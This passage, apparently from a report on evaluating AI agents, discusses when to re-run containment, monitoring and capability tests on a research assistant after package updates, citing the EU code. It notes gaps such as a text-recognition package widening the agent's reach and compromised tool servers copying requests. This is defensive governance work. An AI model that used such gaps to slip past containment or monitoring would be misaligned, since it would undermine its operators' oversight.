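Repeating every test after every change is the strictest approach, but it is impractical for routine package updates. Suppose the research assistant has 40 packages, each with six releases a year, for a total of 240 changes. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks, so full testing of each change would take 4,800 business days, or about 19 years of work for each year of updates. Those evaluations are much more demanding than most operators need, and combining updates into monthly batches would cut the rounds of testing to 12 a year.

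Testing again only when privileges change requires far fewer tests. Google found that fewer than 2% of Go package updates changed privileges, and at that rate the 240 changes would lead to fewer than five new tests a year. The reduction depends on how finely the operator divides privileges, though. Ohm and colleagues used finer divisions and found a rate of 14.7% for the smallest JavaScript updates, which would lead to at least 35 new tests a year.

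Repeating evaluations only when a dependency change brings new access would take less work, but it would miss the text-recognition package, which needs no new access to files or the network because the document server already reads the scans. It would also miss changes in how a tool uses its existing access, such as the new default in GitHub's tool server.

Neither rule offers much protection against compromised releases. A test lasting several days would often finish after the registry had removed the bad version, and the agent might pass the test even with that version installed. Waiting before installing a new release is more useful here than running another evaluation.

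It makes more sense to repeat only the tests whose basis has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New package version with the same tools, functions and privileges | Automatic check of the outside limits |
| New tool, description or default setting | Monitoring tests that use the changed calls |
| New function or skill that could help with a failed task | The failed tasks |
| New privilege that a tool's inputs can reach | Containment evaluation and any affected ability tests |
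| New container settings, proxy or operating system | Containment evaluation |

The EU code similarly lets developers run lighter, automated tests at set points, including when a model's access to tools changes, and doesn't make them repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Under the code, developers should also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The research assistant's operator could write down that the result about scans lapses if any package gains text recognition, and that the result about internal systems lapses if anyone changes the proxy's rules. A program could compare lockfiles and settings after each update and alert someone when a listed condition might apply.

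Someone still has to recognise that a new package matters, which can be difficult when its name and description are vague. Remote tool servers are even harder to monitor, because the operator has no lockfile for them and may not receive a version number. The operator can instead repeat a fixed set of calls every day and look for changes in the tool definitions and responses. This would probably catch a new default, but not a server secretly sending a copy of each request to someone else.
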